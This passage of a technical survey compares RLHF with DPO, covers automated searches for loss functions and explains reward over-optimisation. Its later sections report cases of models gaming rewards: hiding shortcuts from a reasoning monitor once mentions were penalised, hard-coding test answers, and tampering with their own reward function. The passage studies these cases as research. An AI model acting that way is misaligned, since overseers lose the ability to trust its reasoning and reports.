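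This hypothesis predicts that the online gain should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first cut the summaries to two words, which makes writing simpler, and the online gain shrank to about 1 percentage point. They then replaced human preference with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, and the gain fell to zero. A perfect judge under ROUGE-L would have to memorise the reference summaries, so it could also write them. A reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries nearly as well as one the same size as the policy, which is consistent with the idea that judging summaries is simple.

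These are good tests because the hypothesis could have failed them, but the results have other possible explanations. Two-word summaries also give errors less chance to build up, and no learned judge could predict overlap well with references it had never seen. The main evidence comes from one task and one family of fairly small models. The gap also can't be universal, because a model can't check a stranger's birthday without knowing it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites an earlier experiment that found no gap for a Qwen model on factual search queries.

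Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, drop the assumption that both models are flexible enough. With unlimited data and exact optimisation, the result depends on which model falls short:

| Reward model can express the true reward | Language model can express the best policy | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Equal |
| Yes | No | RLHF, or equal |
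| No | Yes | DPO, or equal |
| No | No | Either; equal if both can express the same rewards |

The second row matters most for the argument about likelihood. If the language model can't represent the ideal policy, a good reward still identifies the best policy it can represent, whereas direct fitting may produce a worse one. The third row shows that a poor reward model can waste good data.

Shi and colleagues also find a gap when both models are flexible enough but data is limited. Suppose the reward in a simplified two-token task depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, the error of a reward model that exploits this shrinks like $k \log d / n$, while DPO's error shrinks like $d/n$. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, the numerators are about 69 and 1,000, ignoring constants. DPO can't take advantage of the simple reward because its token probabilities also have to account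 for what the reference model is likely to write next, which involves many more features. The reward model's rate requires an estimator that is impractical to compute, and a practical one does less well. In small experiments with GPT-2 Large, though, reward models began to outperform DPO as the number of comparisons fell.

A competing explanation is sensitivity to wording. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares reward models that use the same data, loss and underlying network but calculate the reward differently. Implicit reward models, which use token probabilities as DPO does, relied more on superficial features of the tokens and so often generalised worse when the wording changed. This is plausible because a paraphrase can have a very different probability from the original. It would also explain why a separate reward model helps, even if judging is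 no simpler than writing.

### Learned rewards and learned losses

A learned reward and a learned loss are both objectives with fitted parameters, but a reward measures how good a response is, while a loss determines how the model's parameters change, given some data and the model's current predictions. One of AdaLFL's losses, for example, flattens out late in training, which affects when an image classifier stops learning, but the loss contains no information about which images are cats.

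A developer can use a reward model to rank responses from a model that played no part in its training, or examine which responses the reward model scores highly. The developer can also keep it and replace PPO with another algorithm. A learned loss is much harder to judge outside the training run, because its usefulness depends on the updates it produces. But a developer can reuse it with different demonstrations to teach a different behaviour, whereas a reward model for polite summaries will keep rewarding polite summaries.

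A model trained with a bad loss may fail to learn what good examples contain, whereas a model trained with a bad reward may efficiently learn to do the wrong thing, and better optimisation can make the result worse.

In these terms, RLHF learns the reward, while people write the algorithm that turns rewards into updates. DPO also learns a reward, stored inside the language model, and people write the loss that trains it. The reward and the algorithm aren't fully separate, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so the scale of a reward model also influences how far the policy moves. Reward-Aligned Distillation goes further and uses a reward to choose the weight of each token in the loss.

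### What comparisons can convey

A comparison between two responses that differ mainly in one feature, such as accuracy, shows directly that the feature matters, whereas a demonstration doesn't show which of its features matter. The comparison also identifies something to avoid. If the responses come from the model in training, the labels cover mistakes it makes, including ones no human writer would think to illustrate. Labellers can also recognise a better summary than they could write, which is how Stiennon and colleagues' models surpassed the human summaries.

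But a choice between two responses conveys at most one bit, so the labels for all 64,832 comparisons in the TL;DR dataset carry at most about 8 kilobytes of information, the equivalent of a few pages of plain text. Such labels can help a model choose among things it can already do, but they can't supply a fact that none of the responses contains. Demonstrations are therefore still useful before preference training, and most developers use both.

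Preference data doesn't record the reason for a choice. In most of Yuan's preference pairs, the rejected response had lost its numbers and dates and was also about half as long, so the labels were equally consistent with preferring facts and preferring length. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model was trained on similarly ambiguous data. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The data also doesn't settle whose choices should count. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers to agree with the researchers, and warned that this would be inappropriate for tasks on which people reasonably disagree.

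Bradley–Terry rewards also carry little information about how much a choice matters. Suppose 73% of labellers prefer the politer of two replies, and 73% notice that one of two medical answers recommends a dangerous dose and prefer the other. Both pairs get a reward gap of about 1, because the gap measures how consistently labellers choose and doesn't separately represent the stakes.

For the same reason, comparisons between answers can't supply the 75% confidence threshold for admitting ignorance. Labellers who know the facts would all rank a correct answer first, "I don't know" second and a wrong answer last. Training on these unanimous labels pushes every reward gap towards infinity, so it doesn't show that the penalty for an error should be three times the reward for a correct answer. To learn that ratio, a developer would have to ask people to compare risks, for example whether they would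 prefer a model that answers and is right 70% of the time or one that declines to answer.

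## Automated search for better loss functions

DPO's logistic curve is only one way to score a pair of responses. If $u$ is the gap between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses, DPO's loss is $\log(1+e^{-u})$, a method called SLiC uses $\max(0, 1-u)$, and another called IPO uses $(u-1)^2$. People chose all three functions, with some help from theory. Other researchers leave the choice to an algorithm that repeats four steps:

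1. Propose a loss.
2. Train a model with it.
3. Score the trained model on a test.
4. Use the scores so far to propose another loss.

The evolution strategies described earlier are one example of this loop. In many recent versions, a language model writes each candidate loss as a few lines of code. This lets the search go beyond a fixed family of formulas and draw on the research literature in the model's training data.

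Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, first had GPT-4 propose loss functions for image classification and gave it the validation accuracy each one achieved. GPT-4 began with cross-entropy plus label smoothing, adjusted the amount of smoothing, tried a squared error, and then combined the two ideas, which improved accuracy again. The three best losses also worked on other networks and in longer training runs.

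### DiscoPOP

In their main experiment, Lu and colleagues showed GPT-4 the code and scores of four existing preference losses and asked for new ones. A program checked that each new loss ran, and sent any error message back to GPT-4. It then used the loss to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model on about 7,000 preference pairs. The fine-tuned model's score came from MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions on which GPT-4 grades the answers from 0 to 10. The search tested about 100 losses. Each training run took half an hour on eight A100 GPUs, so all the runs together took roughly 400 GPU-hours.

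The loss they highlighted, DiscoPOP, blends DPO's logistic loss with an exponential one:

$$f(u) = \bigl(1-\sigma(u/\tau)\bigr)\,\log(1+e^{-u}) \;+\; \sigma(u/\tau)\,e^{-u}, \qquad \tau = 0.05$$

When $u$ is clearly negative, this loss is almost exactly DPO's logistic loss, and when $u$ is clearly positive, it is almost exactly $e^{-u}$. The change is abrupt, with the weight on the exponential part rising from 5% at $u = -0.15$ to 95% at $u = 0.15$. At $u = 0$ the exponential loss is 1 and the logistic loss is 0.69, so switching between them creates a bump. As $u$ increases, the combined loss falls to 0.79 at $u = -0.12$, rises to 0.88 at $u = 0.07$, and then falls towards zero.

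Every pair starts at $u = 0$, where the curve slopes upwards. A small training step from there makes the preferred response less likely relative to the rejected one, which is the opposite of what DPO does. At the search's setting of $\beta = 0.05$, a pair that settles in the dip ends up with the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one about 11 times lower than at the start. DiscoPOP also had the worst accuracy on held-out preference data of the four losses whose training curves Lu and colleagues plotted. They suggest the bump might act as a curriculum or add useful randomness, but they don't test either idea.

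The table compares DiscoPOP with DPO and with two other losses from the same search, DBAQL and PADLL. Other developers had already trained the "official" DPO model with the same recipe. AlpacaEval scores are win rates against GPT-4, and TL;DR scores are win rates against human summaries.

| Loss | MT-Bench (search score) | AlpacaEval (%) | AlpacaEval, corrected for length (%) | TL;DR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
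| DPO | 7.888 | 11.23 | 12.81 | 88.27 |
| DPO, official model | 7.810 | 11.99 | 14.73 | – |
| DBAQL | 7.978 | 10.68 | 11.41 | 84.71 |
| PADLL | 7.941 | 14.07 | 14.89 | 88.54 |
| DiscoPOP | 7.916 | 13.21 | 14.78 | 87.63 |

DBAQL scored best in the search but did worse than DPO on both held-out tasks. DiscoPOP did better than Lu and colleagues' own DPO run on AlpacaEval, but after the correction for length it was only 0.05 points ahead of the official DPO model. On summaries, it was slightly behind DPO. Lu and colleagues chose DiscoPOP from the candidates partly because of its held-out results, so those results probably overstate its advantage.

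On a third task, training GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, DiscoPOP earned higher rewards than DPO while staying closer to the reference model when $\beta$ was between 0.025 and 0.1. It could fail badly outside the range that the search had explored. With $\beta = 0.01$, the model wrote mostly negative reviews, and Lu and colleagues suspect that training got stuck in the dip. This is plausible because the bottom of the dip at that value corresponds to dividing the odds by more than 100,000. With $\beta$ at 2.5 or above, the loss spiked and training collapsed.

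### A family of losses that contains DPO

Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, search a narrower space in which theory supports every candidate. They start from the RLHF objective and replace the KL penalty with a Bregman divergence:

$$D_h(p, q) = h(p) - h(q) - \nabla h(q) \cdot (p - q)$$

The convex function $h$ is called the mirror map, and the divergence is the height of $h$ at $p$ above the tangent drawn at $q$. Choosing $h(p) = \sum p \log p$ gives the KL divergence, and $h(p) = \sum p^2$ gives the squared distance. Following the same steps as DPO's derivation then leads to the loss

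$$\mathcal{L} = -g\Bigl(\beta\bigl[m(p_\theta(y_w)) - m(p_{\text{ref}}(y_w)) - m(p_\theta(y_l)) + m(p_{\text{ref}}(y_l))\bigr]\Bigr)$$

where $g$ and $m$ are increasing functions and $m$ comes from the slope of the mirror map. DPO is the case $m = \log$ and $g = \log \sigma$. With $m = \log$, raising a probability from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as much as raising it from 0.4 to 0.8. With $m(p) = p$, the second change counts 40 times as much. A one-step version of the family drops the reference model and adds a learned form of the SFT loss.

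Each function is a small neural network that can only produce increasing curves. At every step, an evolution strategy makes 256 altered versions of the loss and trains an agent with each. This would take far too much compute with language models, so Alfano and colleagues used a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. The robot could already walk, and they used 1,280 pairs of recorded walks to teach it to stop using one leg. It scored 1,700 on the new task before this training, while a robot trained directly on the task scored 3,900.

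When the researchers flipped 30% of the labels a simulated judge had given the pairs, DPO reached 1,519, the best of nine existing losses (plain SFT) reached 2,049, and the best evolved loss reached 3,417. With data of mixed quality, DPO reached 2,766, the best existing loss reached 3,117, and the best evolved loss reached 3,627. Some of the searches mostly rediscovered known formulas. With $g$ fixed at $\log \sigma$, the two-step search found DPO again, and the one-step search found variations of an existing loss called CPO. One of those variations scored 3,279 with 30% of labels flipped, so most of the improvement with flipped labels didn't require a new kind of formula.

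The evolved losses did not carry over well to language models. The variations of CPO performed about as well as CPO, and the more flexible losses performed poorly. Alfano and colleagues suggest that the flexible losses overfitted to the robot task, where the data covered most situations. The networks had also learned from a narrow range of log-probabilities, between about −14 and −8, and behaved irregularly outside it.

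They then wrote a new loss, TA-MPO, by hand, based on what the evolved losses had in common. Many existing losses nearly stop training on a pair once the preferred response is the more likely one, but the evolved losses and TA-MPO continue to train on it. TA-MPO also moves gradually from SFT to preference training. In three language model experiments judged by Llama 3.1 70B, the best version of TA-MPO won 35.4%, 39.4% and 41.6% of comparisons against GPT-4, while DPO won 30.7%, 37.9% and 32.8%. After a correction for length, DPO was ahead in the first experiment and TA-MPO was about one point ahead in the other two.

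Alfano and colleagues tried three schedules for moving from SFT to preference training, and the schedules' ranking on the robot was the reverse of their ranking on language models. The schedule that worked best on language models was the worst on the robot in all four data settings. The general idea may still have transferred from the robot to language models, but the robot results were a poor guide to which specific loss would work best.

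The earlier *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022) also used a learned function as a source of ideas. It learned part of a reinforcement learning objective, analysed the result, and replaced it with a written formula that also worked well on new tasks.

### Learned penalties for reasoning

In *Beyond KL Divergence*, Yuan, Khandoga and Sankarapu (2026) apply mirror maps directly to a language model. They train Qwen3-1.7B with a variant of GRPO and change only the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Besides the usual KL penalty, they test a squared distance between the two models' token probabilities, a neural mirror map with random initial parameters, and one with initial parameters from an evolution strategy. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over three runs. The models in the last column were trained on the coding problems in the column before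 it.

| Penalty | School maths (GSM8K) | Coding (MBPP) | New coding test (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 77.7 ± 0.6 | 58.3 ± 0.5 | 53.5 ± 1.0 |
| KL | 81.2 ± 0.7 | 59.8 ± 0.5 | 62.1 ± 1.4 |
| Squared distance | 86.7 ± 0.4 | 60.2 ± 0.3 | 62.1 ± 1.2 |
| Random mirror map | 85.1 ± 0.5 | 60.1 ± 0.6 | 59.5 ± 1.5 |
| Evolved mirror map | 85.5 ± 0.4 | 60.8 ± 0.2 | 60.7 ± 0.4 |

The squared distance beat both neural maps in maths and on the new coding test, but on MBPP the evolved map was 0.6 points better, a difference of three problems out of 500. The evolutionary search took 180 full training runs for each task and improved on the random map by 0.4 points in maths and 0.7 in coding. The search had only 12 candidates per round to adjust 380 parameters, so a weak result isn't surprising.

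Yuan and colleagues conclude that random maps are good enough for most purposes and that evolution helps mainly by making results more consistent, though three runs are too few to measure consistency well. It is also unclear how much the shape of the penalty matters. The penalty coefficient was 0.01 for KL and 0.0001 for the neural maps. The penalties are on different scales, so these numbers aren't directly comparable, but weaker regularisation could explain some of the gain in maths.

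### Searching for whole learning rules

The most ambitious searches have taken place in games and robot simulations, where a program can compute the score. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) learned an update rule in toy environments, and the rule achieved "non-trivial performance" on Atari games. Its successor at Google DeepMind, DiscoRL, is much larger.

In *disco rl*, the project page for their paper in *Nature*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe a neural network that defines the loss for a whole population of agents. It takes in each agent's predictions and rewards. The network starts out random, so the updates are random too. The researchers estimate how well the agents perform, compute a meta-gradient, and adjust the network so that the agents learn faster. The agents also make predictions that have no assigned meaning. By the end, some of these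 anticipated large rewards and changes in how random the agent's behaviour would be.

The first version, Disco57, learned from 57 Atari games. According to a reader's notes on the paper, davidlxu (2026), in *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, it scored 13.86 on Atari, averaged over the middle half of results, and outperformed earlier hand-designed rules. Since the rule had learned from those same games, its results elsewhere are more informative. Oh and colleagues report that it also performed well in environments with very different observations and actions, and when training much larger agents. A second version, Disco103, learned from 103 environments and performed even better. This is good evidence that a learned rule can generalise if the search covers enough different tasks. However, the rule is a neural network, so people can't read it as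 a formula. These environments also all supply a reward, which is often missing when training a chatbot.

Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, search for a much smaller component. In GAIL, the discriminator's log-odds, $\ell$, measure how much more typical an action is of the expert than of the agent. Some function then has to turn $\ell$ into a reward, and the standard GAIL choice is $\log(1+e^{\ell})$. GPT-4.1-mini proposed 200 alternatives in three hours, and the search kept those that brought the agent's behaviour closest to the expert's in a simplified version of Space Invaders. The winner was

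$$r(\ell) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(\ell)\,\bigl[\tanh(\ell) + 1\bigr]$$

This is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. At $\ell = -2$, which Chirra and colleagues associate with nearly random behaviour, GAIL's reward is still 18% of its value at $\ell = 0$, while the new function's is less than 1%. On Space Invaders, the agent scored 12.5% higher with the new function than with GAIL.

The function also beat the hand-made alternatives on two other games and had a higher average across five simulated robots, though its median there was slightly below that of one existing method. The result depends on how the discriminator is regularised, with the new function winning in three of five settings and GAIL in the other two. A second search produced curves of nearly the same shape, and this function was also among the top five in a search on another game, so the result is less likely to be luck.

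In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) let a language model rewrite five parts of a reinforcement learning program, including its losses. They ran separate searches for 26 combinations of task and algorithm, and the best program beat the original every time. The median gain was 39.8% for SAC, 83.6% for PPO and 32.1% for DQN, which are all standard algorithms. The largest gain, a factor of 363, came from a robot task where the original program had scored almost nothing. The new program scored 1,825 with a standard deviation of 1,875, so it apparently worked in some runs and not in others.

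Much of this improvement came from starting with weak programs. When Li, Ge and colleagues began from stronger open-source code on nine tasks, the median gain was 2.6%. They also used the same three training runs to pick the best of five finalists and to calculate its reported average. Even if all five finalists were exactly as good as the starting program, the best would appear to beat it five times out of six on any one task, and on all nine tasks about 19% of the time. Three of the nine gains were 20% or more, which is harder to explain by chance.

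The searches did converge on one change, replacing the squared error used to train the value estimate with a loss that grows more slowly for large errors. This change appeared in 16 of the 17 best SAC programs, all five PPO programs and three of the four DQN programs. Li, Ge and colleagues tested four programs on eight other tasks, and three of them improved results on most of the tasks. The fourth relied on fixed step counts and improved results on only two.

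### When the gains are smaller than the noise

*EvoRank* (Patel and Patel, 2026) tested whether losses found this way hold up on new data. Its system ranks hotels in search results using decision trees, and a language model rewrites the gradient of the ranking loss. Quality was measured with NDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant hotels appear near the top. The score seemed to improve steadily during the search. On 60,000 new queries, the selected losses gained between 0.0004 and 0.0014, and the best evolved loss beat its starting point by 0.0002, which is indistinguishable from zero. A random search with the same budget did at least as well, and a standard loss with well-tuned settings scored higher than all of them.

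The reason was noise in the score used for the search. Its margin of error was 0.007 to 0.009, while most changes to the loss altered the true score by less than 0.005, so picking the highest-scoring candidate mostly meant picking the luckiest one. Expert advice to the language model made the search faster but didn't improve the results on new data, and detailed feedback made no measurable difference. Increasing the validation set from 1,600 to 6,000 queries halved the noise and tripled the gain that remained on new data.

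The same system succeeded when Patel and Patel let it change the features and models as well as the loss. About 70% of the apparent gain then remained on new queries, and the best result beat the tuned baseline by 0.0057. Before any search, they recommend building one promising candidate by hand and going ahead only if its gain is at least 2.5 times the noise. The evidence comes from one dataset and decision trees, so it doesn't show that searches for language model losses will fail.

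DiscoPOP's search looks vulnerable to the same problem, though. The two DPO models in the table differed by 0.078 on MT-Bench. If that gap is typical of the noise, the best of 100 equally good losses should beat their average by more than 0.1 through luck alone. The best loss in the search beat DPO by 0.09.

### What the searches cost

The table sets the cost of each search beside the most informative comparison available.

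| Search | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DiscoPOP | About 100 losses, 400 GPU-hours | 2.0 points above DPO on AlpacaEval, but level with the official DPO model after a length correction |
| Mirror maps on a robot | 256 agents per step | Large gains on the robot, none on language models without rewriting by hand |
| Evolved penalties for reasoning | 180 training runs per task | 0.4 and 0.7 points above a random map |
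| Rewards for imitation | 200 functions, 3 hours | Better than GAIL in three of five settings |
| RLDiscover | About 87 GPU-hours for 230 programs | Median gain of 2.6% over strong code |
| EvoRank, loss only | 5 to 40 seconds per candidate | At most 0.0014 on new data, below a tuned baseline |

RLDiscover uses little compute because most candidates get only a short trial. Training all 230 programs in full would take about 1,330 GPU-hours. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) train every candidate in full, 25 times each, and a search of ten generations takes about 1,200 GPU-hours. They banned the standard ingredients of reinforcement learning to force new ideas, and the resulting algorithms were competitive with established ones. The results depended heavily on the choice of language model. On a scale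 with a maximum of 1, the best programs from GPT-5.2 scored 0.65 to 0.69, while those from Claude 4.5 Opus scored 0.37 to 0.47.

These figures don't show which search method works best for the compute it uses, because the tasks and measures differ. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) complained of a severe lack of direct comparisons. A fair test would also give the hand-made loss the same amount of compute. Lu and colleagues kept DPO's settings fixed during their search, but a developer with 400 GPU-hours could instead use them to try DPO with 100 combinations of learning rate, $\beta$ and data.

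A search is easier to justify if many developers can reuse the result, since the compute spent on it then benefits all of them. But the loss then has to work on models and data that the search never used, and the strongest evidence that this is possible comes from games and simulated robots. Chirra and colleagues could average their results over 16 runs because each run took little compute. With language models, halving the noise in a score takes about four times as many test questions or training runs, so small improvements soon take too much compute to detect.

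## How learned objectives fail

With unlimited compute and no noise, a search would find the loss that does best on the measure the developer chose. That measure might still be wrong, and searching harder would not reveal this. The developer could learn the measure too, but would then need another measure to judge it. This regress ends only when a person decides something directly, such as which test or set of labels to use, or whose judgements to rely on.

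### A measure that rewards confident tone

Suppose a developer has two sets of demonstrations for questions that a model gets right 70% of the time. The answers are the same in both, but they are stated flatly in one set and begin with "I'm not sure, but" in the other. The developer puts a weight $w$ on the flat answers and $1-w$ on the hedged ones and trains with NLL, so the best-fitting model answers flatly with probability $w$. An algorithm then learns $w$ from an outer measure that gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0.5 for a confident tone. The average score is $0.7 + 0.5w$, which increases with $w$, so the algorithm raises $w$ from 0.5 to 1. The score rises from 0.95 to 1.2, but the model is still wrong 30% of the time and now sounds certain of every answer.

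Without the bonus for tone, the score would be 0.7 for every $w$, so the meta-gradient would be zero, $w$ would stay at its starting value, and the model would not learn to hedge. The measure itself has to reward hedging. The developer could fit the 0.5 to users' ratings instead of choosing it, but the result would depend on whether those users give lower ratings to misplaced confidence.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people ultimately want with their beliefs about how to get it. For example, people may like a confident tone because it often goes with knowledge, but a reward for the tone itself treats this means as an end.

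Real reward models have a related bias. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), plain statements received an average reward of 4.03, statements with expressions of certainty 0.82, and statements with expressions of doubt −1.86. The human raters behind the preference data did not favour expressions of certainty, but they did disfavour expressions of doubt. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models also gave higher scores to responses with a high confidence rating attached. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that state-of-the-art reward models still have biases, and warns that some of these models may favour the writing style of the language model they were built from.

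In a more extreme experiment, the reward did not score the answer at all. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on a hand-written reward for citations, legal jargon and length. On 320 yes-or-no legal questions, accuracy fell from 50.0% (chance) to 7.2%, while the reward kept rising. The model had mostly stopped giving answers, and the share of responses with a readable answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%.

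A limit of 256 tokens per response was part of the reason answers were missing. The reward favoured responses longer than that, and the prompt asked for the answer at the end, so many responses were cut off before reaching it. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't separate this effect from a learned tendency not to answer. They also prove that never answering is optimal under the reward, but a response with the same citations, jargon and length plus an answer would score equally well, because the reward gives no credit for answering. A learned loss judged by this reward would have the same problem.

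### Over-optimisation

Most measures are better than that one and track quality to some extent, but they can still fail when training optimises them strongly enough. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible responses, whose true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% quality and 40% an irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone. The responses score 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 on that feature, so their rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The worst response has the highest reward, but the original model produces it only 2% of the time and each of the other two 49% of the time.

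The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, $p_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$ rescaled to sum to one, shows what happens as the penalty gets weaker:

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Share of the best response (%) | Share of the worst response (%) | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49 | 2 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.05 | 89 | 5 | 0.613 | 0.857 |
| 0.01 | 77 | 23 | 0.625 | 0.784 |
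| 0.005 | 31 | 69 | 0.634 | 0.555 |

The reward rises at every step, but true quality rises and then falls below its starting point. At first, training mostly replaces the middling response with the best one, but later it replaces the best response with one that had been too rare to matter.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect at OpenAI. Human labels were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the "gold" reward, which they treated as the truth. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from its choices between pairs of responses. The researchers then optimised a language model against a small reward model and tracked the gold reward. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold reward followed

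$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The first formula is for best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest, and the second is for reinforcement learning. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. For example, with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = 2.5$, which takes about 1,400 samples. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-$n$ formula to runs with up to 1,000 samples, and it still held when they tested it with up to 60,000.

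Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold rewards. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence. The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier and did not raise the gold reward at a given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

Removing the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold reward.

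Optimising an imperfect reward doesn't always reduce true quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a reward equal to the true reward plus a constant ranks every response correctly. If the true reward and the error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the true reward still rises by an average of half a point for each extra point of measured reward. True quality declines only if the errors are concentrated in the responses that optimisation favours. The same paper describes a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, which identifies four possible patterns for methods that select among a model's outputs: true quality may keep rising, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

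More recent work asks how far a given amount of preference data can take a model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model of the problem that the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward, and $p$ is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. With $p = 1$ and a large $K$, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.8 standard deviations and 300,000 allow 5.2. Five hundred times as much data therefore raises the ceiling by 37%. The formula also implies that a developer should let $K$ grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because a bigger budget risks over-optimisation.

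A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels in the experiments. For the smallest of three learned reward models, the best gain showed clear diminishing returns as $M$ increased. A curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for 99.2% of the variation in that gain, while a straight line in $M$ accounted for 57.1%. The exact formula is uncertain because a curve in $\log M$ fitted almost as well, at 99.0%.

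In both this study and the 2022 one, a reward model provided the labels instead of people. The studies therefore measure how well one model learns to reproduce another's labels, and more data helps because those labels are correct by definition. But if human labellers dislike expressions of doubt, a model trained on more of their labels will only reproduce that dislike more accurately.

Testing a reward model on held-out comparisons can also miss the problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward models that reason before scoring. They consistently beat simpler ones on validation tasks, but the advantage shrank and often reversed when researchers used them to train a language model.

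### Penalising the visible sign

A penalty can fail in the same way as a reward. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and was not part of any production model.

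Terms related to shortcuts appeared 61% less often in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts grew in line with the signs of them, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from 11 to 46.

The incentives explain why the model hides its shortcuts. Suppose a shortcut earns 1 point, an honest failure earns 0, and the penalty removes 1 point when the model's reasoning mentions a shortcut. A shortcut that the model mentions then earns 0, while a hidden one still earns 1. Training can avoid the penalty by teaching the model either to stop taking shortcuts or to stop mentioning them, and the model keeps the point if it only stops mentioning them.

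In a comparable run where the scoring system no longer had access to the reasoning, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is decent evidence that the penalty caused the drop in discussion. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the rise in shortcuts, since reinforcement learning can encourage them even without it. Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

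The same risk applies to any learned objective that relies on a sign of good behaviour, including one in the model's internal activity. This is why Goodfire's probes read a frozen copy of the model instead of the one being trained. The risk also affects how people should judge reported progress. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) mentions a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Testing that claim requires inspecting the solutions, because searching only the reasoning for admissions of cheating would have shown a large improvement in Google's run too.

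### What a loss does to a model

Even an objective that scores every response correctly might not produce a model that pursues the intended goal. Alex Turner, an AI researcher who writes as TurnTrout, objects to describing any loss as "aligned" with a goal. A loss affects a model by changing its parameters during training, which can happen without the model adopting a low loss as its own goal.

Turner's example is a loss that is supposedly aligned with writing good novels. This could mean that only a good novel gets a low loss, or that training with the loss produces a model that writes good novels when asked. A loss of 0 for a good novel and 1 for anything else fits the first meaning, but a model that never writes a good novel gets the same loss every time and learns nothing. Turner would prefer developers to say how they want the model to think, and then explain why a particular loss should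 produce that thinking.

His 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* applies the argument to reinforcement learning. Reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and these need not include any desire for reward. He defines a reward optimiser as a system that, when it can either get the reward without completing the task or complete the task without reward, reliably chooses the reward. He argues that training is unlikely to produce such a system.

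Language models now often cheat on tests, which seems to count against Turner's view. In a later essay, he replies that this is specification gaming, in which a model finds an unintended way to produce a high-scoring output, such as writing the expected answers to a program's tests directly into the code. He cites an Anthropic experiment that tried to lead Claude step by step to alter its own reward function, which it did in 8 of 33,000 trials. This is only weak support, because a model could value reward without tampering with it, and Turner says nobody knows how to test reliably whether a model values reward.

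He also withdraws one of his original arguments, which assumed that a system would not learn about reward early enough in training for reward to become its main goal. But language models learn about reward during pretraining, so reinforcement learning could strengthen existing reward-seeking thoughts. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that standard training won't produce it spontaneously.

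One commenter on these essays agreed that the distinction is real but argued that asking whether bad behaviour gets a high loss is still useful, because gradient descent tends to correct high-loss behaviour. The same commenter thought that a model selected for low loss in many environments would probably get a low loss in others, and wanted to see Turner's approach lead to better predictions about existing models. Another commenter wanted to keep distinguishing between a reward that favours the wrong behaviour and a correct reward that still leaves the model with the wrong motive. Turner answered that developers could describe each case more plainly, for example as "bad action rewarded".

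A harsher critic wrote that language models do optimise reward and cheat for that reason. Their cheating doesn't settle whether they optimise reward, because a model that does could write the same code as one that has only learned a trick that works.

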